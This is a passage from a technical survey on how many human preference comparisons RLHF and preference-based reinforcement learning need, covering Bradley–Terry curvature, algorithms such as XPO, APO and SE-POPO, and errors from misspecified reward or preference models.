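Much of the gap comes from the accuracy required. The best of the earlier plans for comparing A with D needed 183 labels to reach a standard error of 0.1. With ten labels, the standard error would be about 0.43, more than twice the true difference of 0.2, so choosing between A and D would still be close to guessing. For many purposes that is good enough, since the wrong choice loses only 0.2.

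Counting the possible answers gives a firmer limit. Six answers can form only 64 patterns, so a method can produce at most 64 different estimates. With four features, only 0.3% of directions have an alignment of at least 0.97 with a given estimate. The 64 estimates can therefore reach that alignment for at most 20% of randomly chosen weight vectors. Tung and colleagues' median of 0.97 doesn't contradict this limit, because they measured the correlation between rewards, which gives more weight to features with a wide range. All their participants also had the same target.

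Consistent answers also make early learning fast. If a person never erred, each well-chosen question would halve the set of possible weights. With two features, ten such answers would narrow the direction of θ* from 360 degrees to about a third of a degree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this fast phase ends when the remaining candidate weights predict different preferences only for nearly tied trajectories. After that, the error shrinks like 1/√n. This slow phase makes the theorems' comparison counts so large, but most of the studies stop before it matters.

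The theorems also have to cover every reward within the norm bounds, and some have to cover unknown transitions. The robots in these studies had a few hand-picked features and a simulator that could produce almost any pair of trajectories. A guarantee must also hold for 95% of runs, whereas a median describes the typical participant. In Tung and colleagues' delivery task, the middle half of the participants' correlations spanned a range of 0.25, so six questions worked much better for some people than for others.

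## Why large rewards need many more comparisons

Nearly every bound above contains the curvature constant κ, which grows exponentially with the largest reward gap the norm bounds allow. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this dependence "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and note that all earlier guarantees share it. Their method, XPO, trains a language model by comparing its responses with those of a fixed reference model. If r_max is the largest possible reward gap, XPO's error bound contains a factor of e^(2r_max), so the number of comparisons it needs grows like e^(4r_max), which is about 485 million at r_max = 5.

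The argument that this cost is unavoidable has three premises.

1. When one trajectory is much better than another, people nearly always choose it, so their answers reveal little about the size of the gap.
2. The value of a policy depends on the sizes of the gaps, not only on which trajectory is better.
3. Longer trajectories add up rewards over more steps, so the gaps between them are larger.

The first premise follows from the Bradley–Terry formula, as the label counts for a single pair showed earlier. The other two premises hold only in some problems.

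### When the size of a large gap decides the policy

Suppose again that a clean fast carry is worth 2, a slow carry is worth 1.2, and the fast policy spills one time in ten. The fast policy is better if a spill is worth more than −6. If the agent knows only that a spill is worth either −5 or −7, it has to find out which, because the fast policy is better by 0.1 in the first case and worse by 0.1 in the second.

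The most informative question compares a slow carry with a spill. The person picks the spill once in 494 answers if it is worth −5, and once in 3,642 if it is worth −7. Telling these two values apart with 95% reliability takes about 3,100 labels. If the values are −10 and −12, and the fast policy spills 6% of the time so that the choice between fast and slow is still close, it takes about 460,000 labels. Each extra unit of penalty multiplies the number of labels by e. A better estimator wouldn't help, because comparing a clean fast carry with a slow one gives no information about spills, and the person would pick a spill over a clean fast carry even more rarely than over a slow one.

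The agent could get by with fewer labels if it asked different questions. If the reward falls in proportion to the coffee spilled, the agent can show a fast carry that spills a fifth as much, which is worth 0.6 or 0.2. Comparing it with a slow carry settles the first case in about 320 labels. In the second case, a spill a tenth as large takes about 1,150 labels instead of 460,000. The agent could also show ten fast attempts, one of them with a spill, next to ten slow ones. The fast set totals 13 or 11 and the slow set totals 12, so the majority of 11 answers is enough. The first method assumes that a large spill is exactly as bad as several small ones, and the second assumes that people add up the rewards of separate attempts.

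Whether the third premise holds depends on the task and the person. If each of 20 steps can earn up to 1, the total can reach 20 and κ is 485 million. If only the final outcome counts, the total needn't grow with the number of steps. Ren and Xie put a factor γ in front of the total reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. If people pay less attention to each step of a longer recording, so that γ shrinks like 1/H, the exponential growth disappears. The labels then provide less information about each unit of reward, and the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows like H² instead.

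### Weighting each comparison by its own curvature

κ is also a worst case over every parameter within the bounds. In the four-trajectory example, where the largest real gap gives 9.5 instead of 22,028, a bound proportional to κ overstates the number of labels about 2,300 times.

Some analyses reduce this by giving each observation its own weight σ′ instead of the smallest weight possible. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) does this for a learner that picks one option x per round and receives 1 with probability σ(⟨θ*, x⟩) and otherwise 0. Up to logarithms, its first algorithm has regret of order √κ d√T and its second has regret of order d√T + κd², so in the second κ affects only a term that hardly grows with T. This is possible because regret is measured in terms of the probability of receiving 1. Where σ is flat, a large error in ⟨θ*, x⟩ barely changes that probability,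 so it adds little regret.

In preference learning, the labels follow the flat curve, but an agent that chooses an option worth 2 units less still loses 2 units of reward, however lopsided the comparison was. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses the same weights for prompts and responses with linear rewards. Its algorithm, APO, replaces the data matrix V with a matrix H, the negative Hessian of the log-likelihood plus λI, as the ellipsoid of Lee and colleagues does.

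In each round, APO requests a label for the prompt and pair of responses whose feature difference x has the largest norm ‖x‖_{H⁻¹}, with H computed at the current estimate. After the last round, it averages its estimates and picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. If features have length at most 1, the loss on the worst prompt after T labels is of order B^(3/2) d√(κ/T), up to logarithmic factors.

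κ returns in the last step of the proof, which replaces H with its lower bound V/κ. It reflects something the algorithm really does. Labels on a lopsided pair add little to H, so the pair's gap stays uncertain and APO keeps asking about it, even when the better response is already obvious.

Das and colleagues believe the factor √κ is unavoidable because the loss is in units of reward. The spill example supports this when outcomes are random. But when each response has a fixed reward, as in their setting, the agent only needs to find the best response, and it can do that without knowing the size of a large gap.

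The APO experiments don't test the curvature weighting, because the practical version of APO uses V instead to save computation. On film reviews labelled by a sentiment classifier, a reward model trained on 5% of 5,000 pairs, chosen using V, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. This is evidence that choosing varied pairs helps.

### Comparing single actions

Zhan and colleagues address the third premise with REGIME-action, a version of REGIME in which people compare two actions in the same state. As in the offline version, people judge an action by how well the agent would do if it behaved optimally afterwards. The advantage A*(s, a) measures this relative to the best action, so it is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. A person prefers a to a′ with probability σ(A*(s, a) − A*(s, a′)). The advantage at each step is linear in known features, with separate weights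 for each step.

The method chooses pairs of policies much as REGIME does, but separately for each step h. It runs the first policy of a pair up to step h, then records the state and one action from each policy. After people have labelled all the pairs of actions, it takes the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state.

With R and B as the bounds on the features and weights of a single step, Theorem 3 requires λ ≥ 4R² and, for each step, a number of labels of order

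λκ_adv²B²R²H²d² log(1/δ) / ε²,

where κ_adv is 1/σ′ at the largest absolute advantage. The total over H steps is H times this. Take the earlier case of ten features, ten steps, R = B = 1 and ε = 0.1, but let each step earn up to 1, so that a trajectory can earn 10. The bound for comparing trajectories is then about 2 × 10¹⁸ labels. If a single wrong action never costs more than 1, REGIME-action needs about 10⁹. Neither number is usable, but the second is about two billion times smaller, mostly because κ falls from 22,028 to 5.1.

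The reduction in comparisons depends on mistakes being recoverable. A slow move delays the arm by at most one step, but tipping the cup over the laptop may lower the reward by 10 at once, and then κ_adv is as large as κ.

Optimal future play is also hard to judge. A person who expects the arm to keep moving clumsily may reject a quick move that an optimal policy would finish safely. The answers then reflect advantages under clumsy behaviour, and the theorem no longer applies. Even perfect answers depend on both the person's preferences and how the environment works. If somebody moves the laptop, the agent can still use reward weights learned from trajectories, but it needs new labels on actions. For the same reason, assuming linear advantages restricts the transitions as well as the reward. The theorem assumes the transitions are known, although Zhan and colleagues say that REGIME's exploration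 step would handle unknown ones.

### Comparing against better opponents

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, dispute the second premise. In their setting a language model receives a prompt and chooses one response, so the best policy gives the best response. They attribute the exponential factor to comparing responses with much worse ones. Suppose two responses have rewards of 8 and 10. Compared with a response worth 0, they win 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, and thousands of labels might not be enough to tell which is better. Compared with a response worth 8, they win 50% and 88% of the time.

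Their algorithm, SE-POPO, improves the opponent as it learns.

1. Take the reference model as the first opponent.
2. For T rounds, draw a prompt, get one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, and ask which is better.
3. After each answer, refit the policy to all the answers of this interval, with a bonus for policies that might beat the opponent often.
4. After T rounds, pick one of the interval's policies at random as the next opponent, and return to step 2. Stop after about r_max intervals and output the last policy picked.

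The paper calls the bonus in step 3 preference-based exploration. XPO's bonus favours policies that might earn a high reward, so it favours a policy more when its possible reward rises from 8 to 100, even if that would hardly change any answer. SE-POPO's bonus is an estimated win rate, which can't exceed 1.

Within an interval, Chen and colleagues bound the preference regret, which is the total shortfall in win rate against the opponent compared with always giving the best response. If the KL penalty is small enough, this regret is of order √(dT log(M/δ)), up to logarithmic factors, where M is the number of candidate reward functions. The bound doesn't depend on r_max because labels measure win rates directly. The printed bonus weight seems to be inverted. The proof gives regret of order T^(3/2) with that weight and the stated √T with roughly its reciprocal.

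A lemma then converts win rates into rewards. Let y* be the best response, y the policy's response and y′ the opponent's. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 r_max [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The proof has three cases. Since y is at most 1 better than y′, it beats y′ at most 73.1% of the time, which the proof rounds up to 75%. If y* wins more than 80% of the time, the win rates differ by at least 0.05. If y wins less than 45% of the time, they also differ by at least 0.05, since y* wins at least half the time. In both cases the right-hand side is at least r_max, which no reward gap exceeds. In the remaining case, both responses are close to y′ in reward, where σ is steep enough that a difference in reward produces a difference in win rate at least a twentieth as large.

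The lemma requires a good opponent, but the reference model's reward may be as much as r_max below that of the best response. While the opponent's reward is far below the best, the best response beats it almost always, and a policy with low preference regret must win nearly as often. Such a policy's reward exceeds the opponent's by more than 1 on most prompts, so the gap shrinks by about 1 in each interval until the opponent is within 1 of the best on nearly all prompts.

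The errors accumulate along the way. Each interval adds an error of order r_max√(d log(M/δ)/T) to the share of prompts on which the opponent is still too weak. Over r_max intervals this becomes r_max², and each such prompt can cost up to r_max, which makes r_max³ in total. An error of ε therefore needs T of order d r_max⁶ log(M/δ)/ε². With r_max intervals, the number of comparisons is of order

d r_max⁷ log(M/δ) / ε².

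Chen and colleagues present this theorem as the answer to an open question from Xie and colleagues, who had phrased it as a statement. The theorem shows that learning from Bradley–Terry answers doesn't require exponentially many comparisons when each response has a fixed reward.

The theorem also avoids a second exponential factor, which comes from exploration. Xie and colleagues study Online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and has no exploration bonus. They construct a problem with two responses in which the reference model almost never produces the better one, so nobody gets to label it. With a KL penalty of weight β, Online DPO is likely to stay at least 1/8 below the best regularised value for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01. The regret bound for the greedy method of Wu and colleagues has a similar factor, e^(2/β).

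### How much the polynomial helps

The table compares how the number of comparisons grows with r_max, ignoring constants and all other factors.

| r_max | κ, as in RPO | κ², as in REGIME | r_max⁷, SE-POPO | e^(4r_max), XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 91 | 128 | 2,981 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,600 | 78,125 | 485 million |
| 10 | 22,028 | 485 million | 10 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 25 | 72 billion | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 6.1 billion | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

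SE-POPO's factor is always smaller than XPO's, but it is smaller than κ only when r_max exceeds about 22. At a reward gap of 22, a person would choose the worse response about once in four billion comparisons. Gaps this large are plausible for questions with one correct answer, which Chen and colleagues give as a motivation, but less plausible for matters of taste.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover linear rewards, because it assumes that the preference probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. If the reward is linear, the probability is σ of a linear function, so the probability is not linear. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other preference models by replacing d with a more general measure of complexity, but they don't work out how large that measure is for linear rewards.

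*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) assumes linear rewards, but its regret bound is again exponential in B. Its method, DEPO, follows SE-POPO but adds a larger bonus for pairs when earlier comparisons cover their feature difference poorly. Its preference regret is at most of order e^(O(B)) d√T, plus a term without the exponential. Because this is only an upper bound, the exponential factor may come from the proof rather than the problem. A bound polynomial in B remains unproved for linear rewards, even for single responses.

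DEPO's second bound replaces d√T with √(dT/γ) plus a term that doesn't grow with T. It is meant to be tighter when the compared pairs are varied. To get γ, average the squared component of the feature differences along each direction and take the smallest average. The differences have length at most 1, so γ is at most 1/d, and √(dT/γ) is therefore at least d√T.

### Experiments with language models

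Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, with another model supplying the preference labels. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus.

| Measure after three iterations | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, held-out prompts | 72.37% | 73.01% | 73.33% |
| Average reward, held-out prompts | −2.33 | −2.09 | −2.03 |
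| Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 36.10% | 38.23% | 40.12% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

The differences on held-out prompts are small. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with error margins and found win rates on these prompts of 72.9 ± 0.57% for XPO, 73.2 ± 0.54% for SE-POPO and 74.1 ± 0.53% for DEPO. The larger gain on AlpacaEval is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because Chen and colleagues used that benchmark to choose the strength of the exploration bonus for both XPO and SE-POPO.

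The experiments also don't test the theorem's central idea, an opponent that changes at intervals. All three methods drew both responses from the latest policy, so comparing the methods tests the bonus instead. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop a method like theirs from exploring. None of the experiments varied the size of the rewards, which would directly test whether the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially or polynomially with reward size.

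In a separate test of the choice of opponent, Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO with the opponent's responses drawn either from the current policy or always from the initial model. After three iterations, the win rates were close, at 91.24% with the current policy and 89.44% with the initial model, but the average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63 respectively. (The paper's table swaps these two rewards, as its main results make clear.) As the theory predicts, the model trained against the fixed opponent learned to beat the initial model and not much more. Zhang and colleagues report a similar contrast for DEPO, but their average rewards for the fixed opponent are identical to those in the earlier paper, so this may not be an independent replication.

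### Trajectories with unknown transitions

Chen and colleagues prove their theorem for single responses to prompts and leave token-by-token decisions and multi-turn conversations to future work. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have extended the polynomial bound to trajectories with unknown transitions. The nearest results, such as Ren and Xie's offline bound, still contain constants that measure how hard it is to infer rewards from preferences. The online bound in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) contains two such constants.

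*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies trajectory comparisons with several labellers per pair. Having to learn the transitions adds a separate term of order √(H²d_P³K) to the regret over K episodes, where d_P is the dimension of the transition model. More labellers don't reduce this term, because they all judge the same two runs.

An extension looks possible if the transitions are deterministic. The same list of actions then always leads to the same trajectory, so the best policy is still the one that produces the best trajectory. XPO's theorem already covers unknown deterministic transitions.

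Random transitions are harder because the lemma fails. As in the tabular setting, the policy that wins more often can have the lower expected reward. If a spill is worth −10, a person comparing one run of each policy prefers the fast one 62% of the time, so an agent that maximises its win rate would choose the fast policy and lose 0.4 in expected reward, however many labels it collected. To choose correctly, the agent has to learn how bad a spill is. If it can only compare spills with clean carries, the number of labels it needs grows exponentially with the size of the spill's penalty.

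## When the model of rewards or preferences is wrong

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the probabilities of people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to total rewards. If either assumption is false, some error usually remains no matter how many labels the agent collects.

### A missing feature

Suppose the designer of the four-trajectory example records smoothness but forgets progress. The person still has the weights (2, 1). The agent fits a single weight w to smoothness, which is 1 for B, 0.6 for D and 0 for both A and C. Three quarters of the questions compare B with C, and B wins 73% of those. The rest compare B with A, and B wins 27% of those. Because A and C have the same smoothness, the agent averages the two results, and w settles at 0.47.

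The agent then chooses B and loses 1. The standard error of w is about 0.1 after 400 labels and about 0.01 after 40,000, so more labels only bring the estimate closer to 0.47. The limit also depends on which pairs are compared. If three quarters of the comparisons are between B and A instead, w converges to −0.47, A and C tie for first place, and the agent may choose C and lose 2. Comparing only B with C gives the correct weight of 1 on smoothness, but the agent still chooses B because its learned reward leaves out what makes A good.

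Checking the fit pair by pair would reveal this problem. With w = 0.47, the model predicts that B beats A 62% of the time, but the true figure is 27%, and a few dozen answers about this pair are enough to detect the difference. The check works only for pairs that people have compared.

### Bounds for rewards outside the linear class

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) bounds this kind of error for single decisions, comparing two methods that use the same n labels. The first fits a linear reward and then optimises a policy with a KL penalty of weight β. The second, DPO, fits the policy's parameters directly. If the true reward is linear in d features, the first method's error is of order √(d/n) and DPO's is of order d_P/(βn), where d_P is the number of policy parameters. The KL penalty adds further error to both.

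Suppose the best linear reward differs from the true one by at most ε_app on any option. The bound for reward learning then grows by a constant 2ε_app, because the agent may underrate the best option by ε_app and overrate its own choice by the same amount. In the example above, A and C look the same but their rewards differ by 2, so even the best fit is off by 1 (after adding the constant that comparisons can't reveal). The bound therefore allows a loss of 2, which equals the loss from choosing C.

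As printed, the bound is too optimistic, because maximum likelihood fits only the pairs that people compared. Suppose three options have feature values 0, 0.1 and 1, and true rewards 0.1, 0 and 1. A weight of 1 fits all three to within 0.1, so the theorem limits the loss to 0.2 when there are many labels and the KL penalty is small. But if people compare only the first two options, they slightly prefer the first, and the fitted weight is −1. The agent then ranks the third option last and loses 0.9. The paper restricts estimated rewards to between 0 and 1, so the weight cannot be negative here. With that restriction, the estimate is 0, and the agent keeps its original policy, which may rarely choose the third option. The constant therefore needs a coverage factor as well.

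For DPO, the constant is the smaller of 2ε_app and a term of order β KL(π_θ*, π*), where π* is the best policy under the KL penalty and π_θ* is the best one that DPO's parameters can express. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO's extra error vanishes if β shrinks like 1/√n and the divergence stays bounded.

That condition is strong, because β KL(π_θ*, π*) is exactly the penalised reward the agent loses by using π_θ* instead of π*. As β shrinks, π* concentrates on the best option, and the divergence grows unless DPO's parameters allow π_θ* to concentrate there too. If the policy's scores depend only on smoothness and the reference policy is uniform, A and C must have equal probability. The best such policy earns about 1.22, so it loses 0.78 for every β. DPO helps only if its policy features include something the reward features lack, and a reward model with the same features would then have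 no error either.

Nika and colleagues extend the comparison to trajectories with deterministic transitions, but only for linear rewards.

### Features that nobody knows in advance

A designer who can't list the features can instead assume that similar situations have similar rewards, and measure the similarity of two state-action pairs with a function called a kernel. This amounts to fitting a linear reward with infinitely many features, without having to list them. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) gives an algorithm for this case, PROSTO, which requests one label per episode.

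PROSTO explores much as RPO does, but it adds random functions to the fitted reward instead of drawing random weights. The functions vary most where earlier comparisons say least. Each episode compares the policies planned for two such draws, using estimated transitions. After K episodes, the regret is of order

κ K^(1 − (p−1)²/(2p(p+1))), where p = 1 + 2ν/m,

leaving out logarithms and powers of H. Here m is the number of coordinates that describe a state-action pair, and ν measures how smooth the functions are. For extremely smooth functions the bound approaches the usual √K. With ν = 2.5 and m = 5, it is K^(11/12), so the average suboptimality falls like K^(−1/12). Halving it then takes 4,096 times as many comparisons, whereas the linear bounds need four times as many.

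The slow rate comes from planning, because the guarantee must hold for every value function the agent might compute, and a kernel allows far more of these than a short list of features does. For numerical rewards, the methods with the best known rates divide the state space into regions and learn each separately. That doesn't work when one label covers a trajectory through many regions. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether their rate can be improved. Their method also needs transitions that are linear in the same kernel, and κ is still exponential in H.

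Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, allow any class of candidate reward functions. In place of linearity they assume that the environment has a small coverability coefficient C_cov. This means that, for each step, some fixed distribution over state-action pairs exists such that no policy visits any pair more than C_cov times as often as the distribution does. The coefficient is at most the number of state-action pairs and can be much smaller. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons needed is of order

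C_cov H³ log N / ε²,

up to logarithms, where log N measures the size of the classes of reward and value functions and is about d for functions with d parameters. A constant hidden in this formula grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, as κ does.

This result also applies to classes that only approximate the true functions, to within ε_app at each step. The approximation adds a loss of order C_cov H² ε_app. With H = 20 and C_cov = 10, the factor multiplying ε_app is 4,000, so the guarantee is useful only if the misfit is tiny. Unlike the bound of Nika and colleagues, this one includes the coverage factor.

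With general classes, an agent that fits one reward and then explores can get stuck. Chen and colleagues show this with a two-step problem that has two candidate reward functions. Only the second action matters, and the label is the total reward.

| Candidate | Total if the second action is a₁ | Total if the second action is a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First (true) | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Second | 0.38 | 0.39 |

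While the agent takes a₂, both candidates fit its data perfectly. If the fitting procedure returns the second one, a₂ looks best, so the agent takes it again and loses 0.01 in every episode. An agent that considers every candidate consistent with the data would try a₁, since it might earn 0.40. LPbRL and RPO avoid this problem in the linear case because they track uncertainty about the reward.

### What a single label per trajectory hides

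When the reward is linear, labeling only whole trajectories loses a limited amount of information, because a direction of θ* that never affects a trajectory's total reward doesn't affect any policy's expected reward either.

A small bend in the reward removes this protection. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem with a hidden unit vector v in d dimensions. The agent first picks a direction a from a long list that includes v, and the next state records its choice. The two steps have rewards

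(1 + ⟨a, v⟩ + max(0, ⟨a, v⟩ − b))/3 and (1 − ⟨a, v⟩)/3.

The two ⟨a, v⟩ terms cancel in the total, leaving (2 + max(0, ⟨a, v⟩ − b))/3. If b = 2/3 and the directions in the list are far enough apart, the total is 7/9 for v and exactly 2/3 for every other direction.

If the learner sees the reward of each step, it can work out from the second reward how close a is to v, and it needs only about d²/ε² episodes. If it sees only totals, it has to try the directions one by one, and the list can contain about 1.5^(d/2) of them, or 640 million for d = 100. Comparisons don't help, because any two trajectories that miss v have equal totals, so either is equally likely to be preferred.

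A long horizon H can require many trajectory labels even when the reward is exactly linear. Ren and Xie prove a lower bound of order H⁴/ε² for numerical labels, using a chain with one state per step and two actions, whose reward is linear in one-hot features. A rough calculation gives the same order. The label can be as noisy as a coin flip between 0 and H, so finding which of two actions is better by Δ at one step takes about H²/Δ² runs. Choosing the worse action at all H steps loses HΔ in reward, and setting this equal to ε gives H⁴/ε².

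The number of weights in this chain grows with H. If the same d weights apply at every step, learning under the same noise requires on the order of d²H²/ε² comparisons with well-chosen trajectories. For four features and 20 steps, that is 25 times smaller than the requirement for the chain.

Ren and Xie also study outcomes that combine the step rewards by a known rule other than addition. Their reward process coefficient divides the squared differences between two candidate step rewards by the resulting squared difference in the outcome. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that a run succeeds only if every step does, and that there are 20 steps and the recorded policy picks the right one of two actions half the time. Changing which action is right at one step then alters the outcome of only one run in 524,288, so the coefficient is at least 524,288. A second coefficient measures how much of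 the difference remains in planning, and equals 1 when the rewards are added. If both coefficients are moderate, the number of runs needed is polynomial in H.

### People who judge by regret

People may not compare total rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that they compare regret, which is how much reward the agent's choices gave up relative to the best possible behaviour. The regret of a trajectory, or of a clip from it, is minus the sum of the optimal advantages A*(s, a) along the way, and the person prefers the first of two clips with probability σ(regret of the second − regret of the first).

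*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a case in which two clips both have a total reward of −2 but one has a regret of 4. This could happen, for example, if the arm loses 1 per move until the cup arrives and starts five moves from the goal. A clip of two moves towards the goal has a regret of 0. A clip of two moves away from it leaves seven moves to go, so the total reward for the whole trip is −9 instead of −5. A person who compares total rewards is indifferent between the clips, but one who judges by regret prefers the clip that moves towards the goal 98% of the time.

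The two models also differ in how they account for luck. If the fast policy has an expected reward of 1.5, the slow one has 1.2, and a spill is worth −3, the total-reward model predicts that a person prefers a fast carry that spilled to a slow carry only 1.5% of the time. The regret model predicts 57%, because it treats the fast policy as the right choice and the spill as bad luck. The two models make the same predictions if transitions are deterministic and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

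If the agent treats such answers as comparisons of total reward, it learns the advantage function instead of the reward. This can be harmless, because the expected sum of optimal advantages over a policy's trajectories is J(π) − J(π*), which ranks policies correctly. But the advantages depend on the environment. In the cup example, a clean fast carry and a spilled one both beat a slow carry 57% of the time, so the agent learns no penalty for spilling. If a new cup spills half the time, the agent still chooses the fast policy, even though its expected reward falls to −0.5, which is 1.7 less than the slow policy's.

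The designer's features may also be unable to express advantages. If the only feature is the number of moves in a clip, no weight on it can account for people preferring one of the two clips 98% of the time.

In tests with human answers, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* found that the regret model described people's preferences better than total reward did, and led to better learned rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that total reward still appeals because it is simpler to learn with and much research builds on it. Fitting the regret model requires computing optimal behaviour for every candidate reward. The optimal value is a maximum over policies, so regret isn't linear in θ even when the reward is. The log-likelihood therefore may not be concave, and the bounds for logistic regression no longer apply.

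### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose people prefer trajectory X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each two thirds of the time. No reward function can produce these frequencies, since r(X) would have to exceed itself. A group can answer this way even if each member is consistent. For example, if three people rank the trajectories XYZ, YZX and ZXY, and one of them, chosen at random, answers each question, the group produces these frequencies.

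If every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three trajectories the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. If people compare X with Y ten times as often as the other pairs, the fit puts X's reward 0.59 above Y's, with Z's halfway between, and the agent chooses X only because X and Y were compared more often. A goal based on win rates would still make sense here. An agent that picks one of the three at random wins half of its comparisons against each of them, while no single trajectory wins at least half against both of the others.

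In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) recall the two conditions from decision theory that let a single number rank the options. Preferences must be transitive, which excludes cycles, and complete, so that for any two options the person can prefer one or call them equal.

### Labellers who make systematic errors

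Random mistakes are part of the Bradley–Terry model, but systematic ones aren't. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* considers M labellers who each answer one question per episode, comparing a run of the agent's policy with a run of a fixed reference policy. An ideal labeller would prefer the agent's run with some probability p. Each real labeller may deviate from p, and these deviations add up to at most ω over K episodes. For linear rewards with known transitions, the proposed algorithm has regret of order

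d√(K/M) + dω,

up to logarithms. More labellers reduce the first term but not the second.

No algorithm can avoid an error of order ω. Suppose one of two actions is better by ω/K in win probability, but all the labellers answer at random. Their total deviation is at most ω, and their answers contain no information about which action is better. The agent therefore chooses the worse action about half the time, and its regret is about ω/2. Averaging their answers doesn't help because all the labellers have the same bias. If each is off by five percentage points in every comparison, ω grows in proportion to K, and the guaranteed bound on average regret never falls below about 0.05.

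Ignoring the bias can make regret much larger. If the agent pools all the labels and uses confidence sets that allow only for random noise, its regret can reach order ω√K. With four labellers, 10,000 episodes and an average deviation of one percentage point, ω is 100. Leaving out d and constants, regret is then about 150 for the algorithm that accounts for bias, but can be 10,000 for the one that ignores it, which is no better than never learning.

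The careful algorithm gives less weight to comparisons unlike those it has already seen. Otherwise, a few biased answers in a direction with little data could move the estimate a long way and make the agent explore in the wrong direction for many episodes. The algorithm needs an upper bound on ω in advance, and the guarantee fails if the true value is larger. Regret is measured in win rate against the reference policy, not in expected reward.

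Labellers can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose half have the weights (2, 1) and half have (1, 2). Their pooled answers on A, B and C fit the weights (1.42, 1.42), and the agent chooses D. This is a sensible compromise, since D has the highest average reward and is only 0.2 below each group's favourite. But the pooled labels look the same as those of one person who cares equally about both features, so the agent doesn't learn that the two groups disagree.

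### Several objectives

A person who cares about several things may be unable to choose between two trajectories. Drago and colleagues therefore allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Each trajectory has q rewards, one per objective, and each reward is linear in the same known features. Let δ be the vector of reward differences between the two trajectories, and let s be the length of δ after subtracting its mean from every entry, so s is large when the objectives conflict. Each answer has a score.

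| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (δ₁ + … + δ_q)/2 |
| Second is better | −(δ₁ + … + δ_q)/2 |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | γs + β |

The probability of an answer is proportional to e^(score). With one objective, and with the last two answers removed, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose progress and smoothness are separate objectives with weights 2 and 1, and take γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0. For A and B, δ is (2, −1), and the model predicts that the person will call them incomparable 68% of the time. "Incomparable" is also the most likely answer for A and C, at 46%, although A is better on progress and equal on smoothness. The paper's requirements for a reasonable model cover trajectories that differ greatly on every objective, but not trajectories that tie on one.

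With several objectives, the negative log-likelihood is no longer convex. "Incomparable" must be the most likely answer when the first trajectory is far ahead on progress and far behind on smoothness, and also when it is far behind on progress and far ahead on smoothness. Halfway between these cases, the trajectories are equal on both objectives, so "equal" must be more likely than "incomparable". Drago and colleagues prove that no model can meet these requirements and have a convex negative log-likelihood for every answer. A standard optimiser may therefore stop at a local optimum that isn't the best fit.

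Drago and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the true and the learned answer probabilities. At the global optimum, the divergence is at most of order q^(3/2) d/√n, with the norm bounds treated as fixed. At a local optimum, the bound has an extra term proportional to the share of incomparable answers, and this term doesn't shrink as n grows. In the example, with weights of at most 2 and a quarter of the answers incomparable, the extra term is about 1.4, ignoring constants. A learner that gives all four answers equal probability has a divergence of at most log 4, or 1.39, so the bound doesn't show that the learned model does any better than that. For two objectives, they find the global optimum by splitting the problem into a polynomial number of convex ones. It is not known whether this is possible for three or more.

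Even the best fit can't always recover the separate objectives. With two objectives, the answers don't determine which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives produce the same answers. Every set that fits the answers has the same sum, so with enough data and a global optimum the agent can find the policy that maximises the sum. If there are two objectives, it can also weight them unequally. Each policy it finds this way is optimal for some weighting of the person's true objectives, but the agent may miss some trade-offs the person would have liked to consider.
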